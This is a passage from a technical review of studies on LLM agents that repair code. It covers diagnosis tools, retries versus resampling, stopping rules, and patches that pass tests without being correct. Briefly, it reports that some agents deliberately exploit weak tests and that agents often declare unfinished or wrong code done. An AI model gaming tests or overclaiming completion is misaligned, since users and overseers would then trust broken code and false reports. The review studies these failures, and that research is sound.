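More attempts would probably not have closed that gap. RepairAgent had a budget of 40 commands. Using Haiku 4.5 without the chain, it found half of its 133 successful fixes within the first 12 commands and only 15 after the 30th. This is the study's strongest evidence that a diagnosis adds something repeated test runs do not.

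The size of RepairAgent's gain is uncertain because the researchers had to adapt the agent from Java to Python. Their version may be weaker than the original, which would leave more room for improvement. Its 89.3% score also can't be compared with the scores of agents that never saw the tests used to judge their fixes.

FORECAST needs a failing test to start. Many bug reports do not include one, so a developer or another tool would have to write it first. Smytzek and colleagues did not try building chains from generated tests, and a test that misrepresents the bug could produce a chain about the wrong behaviour.

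A cause chain also does not prove causation. FORECAST checks that each feature separates failing runs from passing ones, but a consequence of the fault can do that too. To establish a cause, the tool would have to change the feature in a running program and see whether the failure disappears, and it does not do this. The typical issue had only one failing test, and in that case even a perfect score is weak evidence, because many incidental features of the failing run will be absent from the passing ones.

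FORECAST joins the entries with "LEADS TO", which implies causation it has not established. When the researchers replaced this with "THEN" and described the entries as observations, mini-SWE-agent resolved 197 issues, almost the same number as before. The gain does not seem to depend on the causal wording.

### Effort before the first edit

FORECAST does some of the agent's investigation in advance, and investigation takes up much of an agent's run. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five models in two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified. On average, the agents took 18.5 turns before their first edit, or 48% of the whole run, and used more than 320,000 tokens per task in those turns. These figures include everything before the first edit, such as learning the project's layout, reading its tests and writing a script to reproduce the bug.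 They are therefore better read as measuring the whole investigation, although *SHERLOC* describes them as time spent locating faults.

The SHERLOC system uses a separate model to investigate the fault. The model can view files, search the code, list the project's folders and trace imports between files, for up to 20 turns. For each place it suspects, it writes a finding with five parts: why the location matters, the root cause, a possible fix, what other code depends on it, and how the change affects the tests. The repair agent then receives these findings along with the issue.

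SHERLOC never runs the program, so it needs no failing test, but it also cannot check its proposed root cause at runtime. In the Chart-24 bug, a careful reader could spot the wrong variable from the code alone, but SHERLOC would have no printed value of g to confirm it.

Across the ten combinations of model and agent, the findings raised the share of resolved tasks by an average of 4.39 percentage points, and the improvement was statistically significant in five. Tamoyan and colleagues also report a gain of 5.95 points, but that figure takes the better of two results for each combination. One of the two depends on a judge that had seen the correct patch and rejected poor findings, so a developer could not obtain it in practice. Token use fell more consistently. Even counting the tokens SHERLOC itself used, agents used 36.7% fewer tokens on average before their first edit and 23.1% fewer in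 total.

Weaker models gained the most. Qwen3-Next-80B in OpenHands went from 38.6% to 50.4%, while the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B barely changed. The strongest model, MiniMax-M2.5, did worse with the findings, falling from 74.4% to 70.4% in SWE-agent and from 72.2% to 67.2% in OpenHands, although only the OpenHands drop was statistically significant. Smytzek and colleagues tested FORECAST on two smaller models with extended reasoning turned off, so its large gains may likewise not carry over to the strongest current models.

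Findings helped even without the root cause. With Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent, complete findings raised the success rate from 44.7% to 54.0%. Findings without the location and root cause still raised it to 51.2%, and those without the idea for the solution raised it to 50.8%. Each part may make up for the absence of another, because a good description of the solution often reveals the cause.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

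An agent that relies on a wrong diagnosis can do worse than one with no diagnosis. Tamoyan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score SHERLOC's findings against the correct patches, then compared Qwen3-Coder-480B's results in OpenHands with and without those findings. Good findings raised the success rate from 74.8% to 80.4%, while poor ones lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3%.

The researchers also gave agents findings from a different, randomly chosen task. They describe the results as close to the baseline, but their full figures show that the success rate fell in nine of the ten combinations, and by about 5.5 points on average across all ten. MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-agent dropped from 74.4% to 61.0%. A strong model evidently does not always recognise that a diagnosis is irrelevant to its task.

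In FORECAST, by contrast, another issue's chain did no detectable harm, possibly because a cause chain lists observations and leaves the agent to find the fix, while a SHERLOC finding contains a cause and a proposed solution that the agent can carry out. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is only a guess. Smytzek and colleagues did not test a misleading chain that was related to the failure, which would be harder for an agent to recognise than one about another bug.

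Checking a diagnosis before using it would reduce the risk. Tamoyan and colleagues built a checker that compares a finding with five other investigations of the same issue, without access to the correct patch. By GPT-5.2's scores, 79% of the findings it accepted were good, and it accepted 70% of all the good findings. But it requires five extra investigations for every issue, and the researchers have not measured whether it improves repairs.

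### The case for trying again

A retry needs only a model and a command that runs the tests. FORECAST has to modify the program and record its runs in detail, which took a median of 40 minutes per issue and almost 11 hours for the slowest. For four of the five agents, that was longer than a single repair attempt. The diagnosis reduced Haiku 4.5's cost per resolved issue from $0.85 to $0.49, excluding machine time. Reusing one diagnosis for several attempts spreads the machine time across them, so diagnosis is better suited to bugs that an agent has already failed to fix than to bugs that nobody has tried to fix.

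Many attempts succeed without special diagnostic tools. Mini-SWE-agent with Haiku 4.5 resolved 56% of the issues without a cause chain, for about 29 cents an attempt. For 75% of the issues, at least one of the five agents succeeded, though someone would still have to identify the successful patch among the five. These agents did investigate the issues, reading code and running commands before editing.

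A separate diagnostic stage does not guarantee better results either. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of system on 19 security vulnerabilities in Java programs. One was a fixed pipeline built around the test-feedback loop. Another divided the work among several agents, one of which had to explain the root cause before any other agent wrote a patch.

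With GPT-5, the system with the root-cause agent repaired 13 vulnerabilities and the fixed pipeline repaired 12. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system repaired 8 and the pipeline 10. A single agent that planned its own steps repaired 12 with GPT-5 and 13 with Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code, a general coding agent without a separate root-cause stage, repaired 16 with Sonnet 4.5. On the hardest tasks, the system with the root-cause agent went through repeated rounds of analysis and patching, which greatly increased its cost.

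With only 19 tasks, differences of one or two are not informative. Every system also received an input that crashed the program, details of the crash, and the code change that had introduced the vulnerability, so much of the diagnosis was already done. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether diagnosis is useful, but they suggest that assigning diagnosis to a separate agent may not be worth the extra cost, especially when a capable general agent can investigate as it works.

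DebugRepair makes a reasonable compromise by trying the quicker repair first and collecting runtime values only if that fails. Some errors, such as a misspelled name or a missing import, have an almost obvious cause, and collecting more evidence would waste time. The weakness is that DebugRepair diagnoses the fault only after a test fails. If its first attempt at Chart-24 had clamped g, every test would have passed and DebugRepair would have stopped without printing any variables.

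## What repeated attempts gain and lose

If a first repair fails, the agent can usually try again, and some of the extra attempts succeed. But each one tends to gain less than the one before, and can also break a program that already works. The result depends on what information the model is given for each new attempt and on what makes the loop stop.

### Most of the gain comes early

Kiecker and colleagues measured how much each extra repair adds, using four published repair tools and a plain exchange of messages with a model. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. Each tool ran with three low-cost models (Gemma-4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o-mini) and could make up to ten repairs.

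For each repair, the table shows the percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous step, averaged across the three models. The last column is approximate because it was calculated by multiplying the study's averages for repairs five to ten.

| Workflow | Task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repairs 5–10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exchange | Writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12 |
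| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| OCI, tests in the first prompt | Writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| OCI, no tests in the first prompt | Writing code | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Three or four repair attempts would be a reasonable limit for most of these tools. But with the plain exchange, stopping there would leave unsolved a noticeable number of tasks that further attempts would solve.

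The two versions of OCI show why a large first gain can be misleading. In one, the model is given the tests before it writes any code. In the other, it first gets information about what the tests require from the first failure report, and completed tasks then rise almost tenfold. Much of that increase probably comes from the report supplying missing information about the task rather than from fixing bugs.

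The curves for one tool had similar shapes whichever model it used, so Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the design of the feedback and the workflow matters more than the model. They did not repeat every configuration, and they note that stronger models may need fewer repairs.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, and MBPP, a similar set from which Arimbur used 257. Allowing four repair attempts raised the success rate by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP. The first two attempts produced 76% to 95% of the gain.

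Success also depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and returned a wrong answer. The error message identifies an undefined name, but the model has to work out which step produced a wrong answer. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick used all its attempts, going from a wrong answer to an undefined name, back to wrong answers and finally to a program that ran too long.

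A limit of three or four repairs can allow more than three or four agent turns, because one turn may only read a file. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised its coding agent's limit from 25 turns to 150 and reached a success rate of 61.4%. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, extra turns help most when the limit is low. Once that gain levels off, most further improvement comes from running several separate attempts and choosing between them.

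### The Debugging Decay Index

An earlier study tried to describe diminishing returns with a formula. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, modelled the effectiveness of successive debugging attempts as exponential decay:

```
E(t) = E0 × exp(−λt)

E(t) = effectiveness of attempt t
E0   = effectiveness of the first attempt
λ    = rate of decay
```

A larger λ means that effectiveness falls faster with repeated attempts. Effectiveness halves after ln(2)/λ attempts and falls by θ percent after ln(100/(100 − θ))/λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so effectiveness halved after 1.5 attempts and had fallen by 80% after 3.5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ was 1.33, so effectiveness halved after about half an attempt. The index rounds these numbers up to whole attempts.

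Adnan and Kuhn tested 18 models on HumanEval. The curve fitted 13 of them very well and three, including GPT-4, poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few data points to fit a curve. HumanEval is therefore too easy to measure the decay of current frontier models. Adnan and Kuhn also caution that the values of λ apply only to the problems used to calculate them.

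The curve also doesn't prove that a model gets worse at debugging as it continues. Suppose an agent has failed 100 tasks. It has a 60% chance of fixing each of 50 tasks at every attempt and no chance of fixing the other 50. On average, it fixes 30 tasks at the first attempt, 12 at the second and about 5 at the third. The agent's ability never changes, but it fixes fewer tasks each time because fewer fixable ones remain. These numbers follow the formula exactly, with a λ of 0.92.

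Still, a long conversation full of failed code could make later attempts worse, and Adnan and Kuhn tested a remedy they call a fresh start. When the formula predicts that effectiveness has fallen by 50% or 80%, the system clears the conversation and gives the model only the original problem. The model still gets six attempts in total.

Across nine models and both thresholds, 16 of the 18 results were better than continuous debugging, and the other two were worse by a single problem. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6% to 82.3%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B rose from 84.1% to 92.1% and used fewer tokens.

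These results support restarting but not the formula's timing, because the study did not test restarts at other points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula placed the restart after only one or two attempts. A fresh start differs from the Ralph technique, in which the next session inherits any bad code left in the files.

### Repairing the failed program or starting again

Starting fresh on every attempt is called resampling. The model works from the original task each time and never sees its earlier failures. Resampling is the fairest comparison for a repair loop, because a model that produces varied answers will solve more problems with ten attempts than with one, even if it learns nothing between attempts.

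Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repair with resampling, using the same number of generated programs for each. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama on HumanEval and on APPS, a set of harder programming problems. For GPT-4 on APPS, variety among the first programs mattered more than the number of repairs. When it wrote ten different programs and repaired each once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of resampling. When it wrote only two programs and made ten repairs of each, the ratio fell to 0.97.

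The quality of the explanation of a bug limited how often the repair worked. When Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations for 40 failing programs with ones written by human programmers, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. None of GPT-4's explanations indicated uncertainty, yet 32 of 80 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 written by the programmers.

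In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) repeated the comparison with three small Qwen2.5-Coder models and separated the effect of seeing a failed program from the effect of seeing its test output. The models had up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| What the model saw on a retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
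| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

With the smallest model, repair from test output scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than resampling. A study that compared repair only with a single attempt would wrongly attribute the gain to the feedback, when it came from trying more than once.

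The test output added no measurable benefit over the bare notice. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model shown its failed program tends to reproduce it. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Adding correct solutions to other tasks to the prompt had no effect, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the harm.

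The penalty also appeared in two DeepSeek-Coder models. Across the six configurations Verma tested, it was smaller when the model's first attempts were better, which makes sense because a good first attempt is a better starting point for edits. Returns also diminished under resampling, where failed code doesn't accumulate in the conversation. This fits the explanation that the easier tasks are solved first, leaving harder ones for later attempts.

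Repair looks better in results from stronger models. In Arimbur's comparison, five rounds of repair solved more HumanEval problems than five independent samples with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%). The methods tied with Qwen3 32B, and resampling solved more with Llama 3.1 8B. Repair used fewer tokens with every model, but it stopped at the first success, while resampling appears to have drawn all five samples for every problem. The two methods also used different randomness settings, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the error message.

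In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested full coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each of the five attempts was a whole agent run of up to 300 turns.

When the agents made successive attempts and learned after each one whether the tests had passed, they solved an average of 87.1% of tasks at least once, compared with 82.0% when the attempts were independent. All three models did better with successive attempts. Each run began in a clean environment, with a summary of the previous run written by a model instructed to find the root cause of any failure. The agent could therefore work from a diagnosis without building on broken code. But the same tests were used for the feedback and the final score, so some of these solutions may be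 fitted to the tests.

Without test results, the order reversed. Independent attempts, from which the agent chose the best, solved 72.3% of tasks. Successive attempts solved 69.3%, barely more than the 68.2% for a single run.

Factors other than model strength also matter. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent samples consistently beat sequential ones on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, even with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, these studies suggest that an agent should build on a failed attempt when it has learned something specific from that attempt, and otherwise start again.

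### When another revision lowers the odds

The success rates above mostly count a task as solved once any attempt succeeds. They therefore can't show whether a later revision would break the solution. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, use a simple model that allows for both outcomes:

```
change in q = (1 − q) × α − q × β

q = chance that the current program is correct
α = chance that a revision fixes a wrong program
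β = chance that a revision breaks a correct program
```

The first term is the expected gain from fixing wrong programs, and the second is the expected loss from breaking correct ones. When q is greater than α/(α + β), the loss is larger than the gain, so another revision lowers the expected correctness of the result, even if the model is good at repair.

Gao and colleagues measured both rates for the model Qwen2.5-14B. Without test results or other evidence, it fixed 126 of 135 wrong programs (α ≈ 0.93) and broke 10 of 135 correct ones (β ≈ 0.07), which puts the threshold at 126/136, or about 0.93. One more revision of every program should raise the share of correct programs by about 13 percentage points if 80% are currently correct, but lower it by about 2 points if 95% are.

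Running a test changes the calculation because it gives information about q. If a valid test fails, the program is wrong, so q is 0 and a revision can't reduce it. If every test passes, q rises, possibly past the threshold. A loop that revises only after a failure uses this information.

The threshold is an average, and tasks vary widely. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, all the correct programs that broke came from four of the 27 tasks, and an extra revision did no observed harm on the other 23.

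### What happened when revision was compulsory

Gao and colleagues tested how often a correct program stays correct through repeated revision. They had Qwen2.5-7B revise its code three times, whether or not it already worked, on 30 function-repair tasks based on HumanEval. They ran each task five times with each of six kinds of feedback, for 900 runs in all. Hidden tests helped determine which programs were correct. The table shows the percentage of correct programs after each revision for four of the six kinds of feedback.

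| Feedback before each revision | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error trace from the current program | 82.0 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| Pass or fail for the current program | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Error trace from an earlier program | 68.7 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| None | 68.7 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

Current traces gave the best result after one revision but also the sharpest fall after two, from 82.0% to 67.3%. Over the same two revisions, the share of runs that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 84.7%. By the third revision, 16% of the runs had found a correct program and then lost it, compared with 8% when the feedback was only a pass or fail result. The loss of correct programs therefore depended on the feedback as well as the number of revisions.

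An ordinary test-feedback loop would have kept most of those correct programs, because it stops when the tests pass. The experiment applies more directly to a loop without this stopping rule, such as the shortest form of Ralph, or to one that continues because an unrelated test is failing. It may also apply to large tasks, where finished parts of a program remain open to edits while the agent works on the rest.

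Frontier agents may break correct code at a different rate than the models in these experiments, which had at most 14 billion parameters. The programs were also single functions from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' training data. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75.3% to 73.0% when it refined its work without test results. This may reflect a similar problem, but the drop is about two tasks out of 89.

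### Error traces from code that has changed

Feedback in a free-running loop also affects which programs become correct in the first place, so comparing such loops doesn't measure breakage cleanly. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues saved one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 tasks. They gave a model the same saved program with different feedback and let it either revise the program once or return it unchanged. With five runs per task, each cell of the table covers 135 revisions.

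| Feedback | 7B fixed | 7B broke | 14B fixed | 14B broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Pass or fail for the current program | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| Error trace from the current program | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Outdated error trace | not tested | 12 | not tested | 34 |

The outdated trace came from the wrong version of the program, but the prompt presented it as describing the correct one. It led the 14B model to break 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 when the trace was current. The difference is 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0). Of the 12 comparisons planned for the two models, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

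One task was to repair a function that encrypts text by shifting each letter along the alphabet. The wrong version shifted letters by 12 places and the correct version by 4. Given the old trace, the 7B model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The trace was accurate, but for an earlier version of the program. The 14B model did not make this mistake, though it broke correct programs in 12 of the 27 tasks.

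Neutral text of about the same length led the 14B model to break 17 correct programs, so outdated information isn't the whole explanation. Receiving a long report may itself encourage edits. The difference between the outdated trace and the neutral text was not statistically significant after correction.

The format of the replies also caused some of the breakage. All five programs that the 7B model broke after seeing a current trace belonged to one task, and each time the model had replied only that it was done. Because the reply contained no code, the experiment counted it as an invalid patch instead of leaving the correct program in place.

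An agent can easily end up with outdated traces. It may edit the code several times between test runs, and older results stay in its context until the harness removes them. A new session may also rely on notes about a failure that an earlier session fixed. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of an outdated trace presented as current, but not how often agents encounter one.

### Who decides that the program is finished

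Gao and colleagues then applied several stopping rules to the 900 recorded runs. Each rule accepted the first revision that met its condition and rejected the run if none of the three revisions did. All the rules were applied to the same programs, so differences in the results come from the rules alone.

| Condition for stopping | Runs accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted and correct, of all runs | Average revisions |
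|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent declares itself done | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% | 1.03 |
| The agent is done and the visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% | 1.55 |
| The agent is done and extra tests pass | 77.8% | 0% | 77.8% | 1.56 |
| A separate 14B model accepts the code | 79.4% | 4.6% | 75.8% | 1.52 |

The agent nearly always marked its work as done after its first revision, and 29.5% of the programs it accepted were wrong. Requiring the visible tests to pass cut this to 2.4% and increased the number of correct programs, because some runs continued to a later revision that worked. Each run took about half a revision more on average. These results strongly support the basic test-feedback loop, at least for short functions with suitable tests.

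The percentages are uncertain because there were only 30 tasks. The 95% interval for wrong programs runs from 15.4% to 44.5% when the agent decides alone, and from 0% to 7.7% with the visible tests. The extra tests let no wrong program through in this sample, but the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. The extra tests and the hidden tests also came from the same benchmark, so wrong code may pass more often where the available tests are weaker.

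### Checkpoints and the evidence-bound contract

Gao and colleagues used these failures to derive a set of rules they call an evidence-bound contract. The harness enforces the rules, so they don't depend on the model's memory. Much of the contract relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the contents change, so does the hash.

One pass through the loop works as follows:

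1. The harness runs the tests and stores the result with a hash of the code and a hash of the test suite.
2. Before using a stored result, it compares the hashes with the current files. If they differ, it can rerun the tests, leave the code alone or ask for help, but it may not base a patch on the old result.
3. The model chooses one of three actions: keep the code, patch it or escalate the problem. A reply that contains no usable patch cannot replace the program.
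4. The harness tests any patch before accepting it. If the patch fails, the harness keeps the current version or returns to the last one that passed, known as a checkpoint.
5. The loop stops only when the accepted version meets the completion rule. Otherwise it continues until the budget runs out.

Gao and colleagues checked which of the recorded breakages the rules would have prevented. Comparing hashes would have blocked every breakage that followed an outdated trace, 12 with the 7B model and 34 with the 14B model. This is almost true by definition, since the experiment supplied those traces on purpose. Adding the three fixed actions would have reduced the total number of broken programs from 19 to 2 for the 7B model, but only from 69 to 33 for the 14B model. In the remaining cases the model wrote a valid but wrong patch, which comparing hashes can't detect.

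Checkpoints with extra tests would have caught all but two of the 14B model's breakages, but they protect only the behaviour those tests cover.

The researchers also released StateSeal, a program that implements the rules that a harness can enforce. It passed all 35 tests in which they deliberately introduced faults. These tests show that StateSeal follows the contract, but not that it helps agents repair more programs.

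### The guard's cost in missed repairs

Blocking recorded mistakes is easier than improving a live loop, where rejecting a patch changes what the model does next. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a new comparison with the 7B model, using the 27 saved pairs of correct and wrong programs. The unguarded version accepted every readable patch. The guarded version checked that evidence was current, accepted only patches that passed the extra tests, and kept a checkpoint. Both versions had three steps.

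The unguarded loop broke 13 of 135 programs that were correct at the start, while the guarded loop broke none. All 13 came from three tasks, so the difference was not statistically significant. The guarded loop repaired 93 of 135 programs that were wrong at the start, compared with 100 for the unguarded loop.

A likely reason for the lower repair rate is that the guard discards partial repairs, such as excluding all century years in the leap-year example. The model then has to find the complete rule in one step.

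The researchers decided before the experiment that the guard had to reduce the number of wrong programs the loop accepted as finished, without lowering the share of correct completions by more than 5 percentage points. It met neither requirement. Wrong completions went from one to zero out of 270, too few to show an improvement. Correct completions fell from 219 to 211, a drop of 3.0 points, but the uncertainty around that estimate extended to a drop of 8.5 points, which is beyond the 5-point limit.

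The guarded loop ended with 228 correct programs and the unguarded loop with 222, counting final programs rather than declared completions. But half of the programs were correct at the start, which favours the guarded loop. Missed repairs would matter more in a loop that begins with a failing test, because it starts from a wrong program.

### Repository experiments with few finished tasks

Gao and colleagues also tested the contract on 24 historical bugs from nine Python projects. They used four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Devstral Small 2. Each model made 288 runs, some with the contract and some without, using either current or outdated test results.

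Only 27 of the 1,152 runs ended in an accepted completion, and 10 of those were wrong. All four wrong completions from Qwen2.5-14B came from runs without the contract. All six from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came from runs with it, because incorrect patches passed the tests used as a gate. The other two models had no wrong completions but finished only ten runs between them. These numbers are too small to show whether the contract helps.

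The limit of 15 actions per run probably contributed to the low numbers. Searching for code, viewing a file and running a test each used one action, and the agents in Tamoyan and colleagues' study needed an average of more than 15 turns to reach their first edit. For three of the four models, at least 276 of the 288 runs used all 15 actions.

In another 576 runs, the researchers varied the limit on Devstral's revisions from one to eight. The limit had no significant effect, but the agent rarely made enough edits to reach it, so the experiment gives little information about whether long repair loops improve or damage code in a real repository.

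## Why code that passes the tests can still be wrong

A loop that stops at the first passing program avoids needless revisions, but it relies entirely on the tests to determine whether code is correct. Tests can pass wrong code, which makes the loop stop too early, or fail correct code, which makes it keep changing the program unnecessarily. Some agents deliberately exploit weak tests, but both errors also occur when an agent makes no attempt to cheat.

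### Many programs pass the same tests

A function that takes a list of numbers has practically unlimited possible inputs, and its tests try only a few. Any program that gives the right answers on those few passes, even if it gets the rest wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give an example from HumanEval. The problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that picks out the positive numbers and then converts each to an integer, so 2.5 comes back as 2. The problem's original tests contain only integers, which the conversion leaves unchanged, so the function passes them all.

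More tests with integers would not expose this mistake, but one test containing 2.5 would, so the choice of inputs matters more than the number of tests. The researchers inspected ten wrong programs that had passed and also found some that failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, and others that were too slow for large inputs.

Researchers in program repair call a code change that passes the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. A plausible patch overfits to the tests if it fits the tested cases but not the behaviour they were meant to represent. The special case for 1900 in the leap-year function is an extreme example. The integer conversion is more typical, because nothing about it suggests that it was written just to pass the tests.

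### What happens when a loop selects the first pass

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task and the harness accepts the first one that passes. Each attempt is correct with probability p, and wrong but passing with probability w. Assume for now that correct code always passes. The remaining attempts fail, with probability r = 1 − p − w, and the loop reaches a later attempt only if all the earlier ones failed. The chances of each outcome within N attempts are:

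```
accept correct code = p + r × p + r² × p + … + r^(N−1) × p
                    = p × (1 − r^N) / (p + w)

accept wrong code   = w × (1 − r^N) / (p + w)

share of accepted code that is correct = p / (p + w)
```

The number of attempts cancels out of the last line. More attempts make the harness more likely to accept something, but they do not make the accepted program more likely to be correct. If p is 0.30 and w is 0.05, the accepted program has about an 86% chance of being correct, whether it took one attempt or a hundred. That chance changes only if p or w changes, for example through a better model or a better test suite.

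The formula applies to one task at a time. Across a mixture of tasks, extra attempts can lower the share of accepted code that is correct. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are easy, with p = 0.30, and 50 are hard, with p = 0.05, and w = 0.05 for both groups. Accepted code is correct about 86% of the time on the easy tasks and 50% on the hard ones. The table shows the expected results.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with correct code accepted | Tasks with wrong code accepted | Tasks with nothing accepted | Correct share of accepted code |
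|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 77.5 | 77.8% |
| 3 | 37.9 | 12.0 | 50.2 | 76.0% |
| 10 | 58.6 | 23.3 | 18.1 | 71.5% |
| No limit | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0 | 67.9% |

Allowing ten attempts instead of one lowers the share of accepted programs that are correct from about 78% to 72%. The agent solves most easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes come increasingly from hard tasks, which account for 22% of accepted programs with one attempt and 40% with ten. A program that first passes on the tenth attempt is correct only 56% of the time.

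The extra attempts more than triple the number of correct programs, but whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If one wrong program cancels the benefit of two correct ones, the best limit in this example is five attempts, even if attempts are free. Each attempt after the fifth is expected to do more harm than good.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests to accept programs and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge them. They collected 50 programs per MBPP task and, for most models, at least 200 per HumanEval task.

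Among programs that passed the tests, the share that were wrong was larger for weaker models. This limits the accuracy a weak model can reach by retrying. If 70% of its passing programs are correct and a stronger model is correct 75% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't match that accuracy however many times it retries. For several models in the study, this limit was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

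The share of wrong programs among accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts, as it does in the worked example. The researchers explain this with a similar model of easy and hard tasks. They estimated its parameters for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, counting a task as easy if Llama solved it in at least half of its attempts. The original tests rejected about 75% of Llama's wrong programs. The table converts the researchers' estimates into p and w.

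| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks | 58% | 42% |
| p | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| w | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Correct share of accepted code | 96% | 37% |

With these values, about 84% of accepted programs are correct after one attempt, and about 72% with unlimited attempts. Passing the same tests is fairly reliable evidence of correctness on easy tasks but misleading on hard ones, because the model writes more wrong programs for hard tasks, so there are more chances for one to pass.

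Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. They give no evidence about the right penalty for any real project, which would depend on the software, since a bug in a private script matters less than one in a payment system.

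The share of wrong programs rose quickly with Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly with the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain why. All of these models are old, and current ones solve nearly all such problems at the first attempt. The mechanism still applies to harder work, where each attempt is less likely to be correct, but the percentages do not transfer.

### When each attempt depends on the last

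In an ordinary test-feedback loop, the attempts are not independent, because the model sees the previous failure. The values of p and w can then change from one attempt to the next, and the formula becomes a weighted average:

```
correct share = Σ s(k) × p(k) / Σ s(k) × [p(k) + w(k)]

s(k) = chance that the loop reaches attempt k
p(k) = chance that attempt k is correct, if the loop reaches it
w(k) = chance that attempt k is wrong but passes, if the loop reaches it
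```

The number of attempts no longer cancels out, so feedback can make the accepted code better or worse. Take the hard task above, where p and w are both 0.05. If an error trace reveals the real fault and raises p to 0.15, a program accepted on the next attempt is correct 75% of the time instead of 50%. If the trace mainly reveals which value the test expects, it may raise w to 0.15, and the share falls to 25%. If it triples both, the loop finishes sooner but the share stays at 50%.

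A model may also write nearly the same failed program again, as Verma's small models often did. Both p and w are then close to zero, so the retry mostly wastes time.

Researchers have to measure which effect is stronger. On the short functions that Gao and colleagues used, only 2.4% of the programs accepted with the visible tests were wrong, so feedback does not always lead to widespread overfitting.

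### Plausible patches in 2015

Program repair researchers ran into this problem long before language models. In the years after GenProg appeared, they mostly judged repair systems by whether their patches passed the tests that had guided the search. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches themselves. It covered GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, on a set of 105 defects in C programs, though RSRepair's results covered only 24 of them.

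| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
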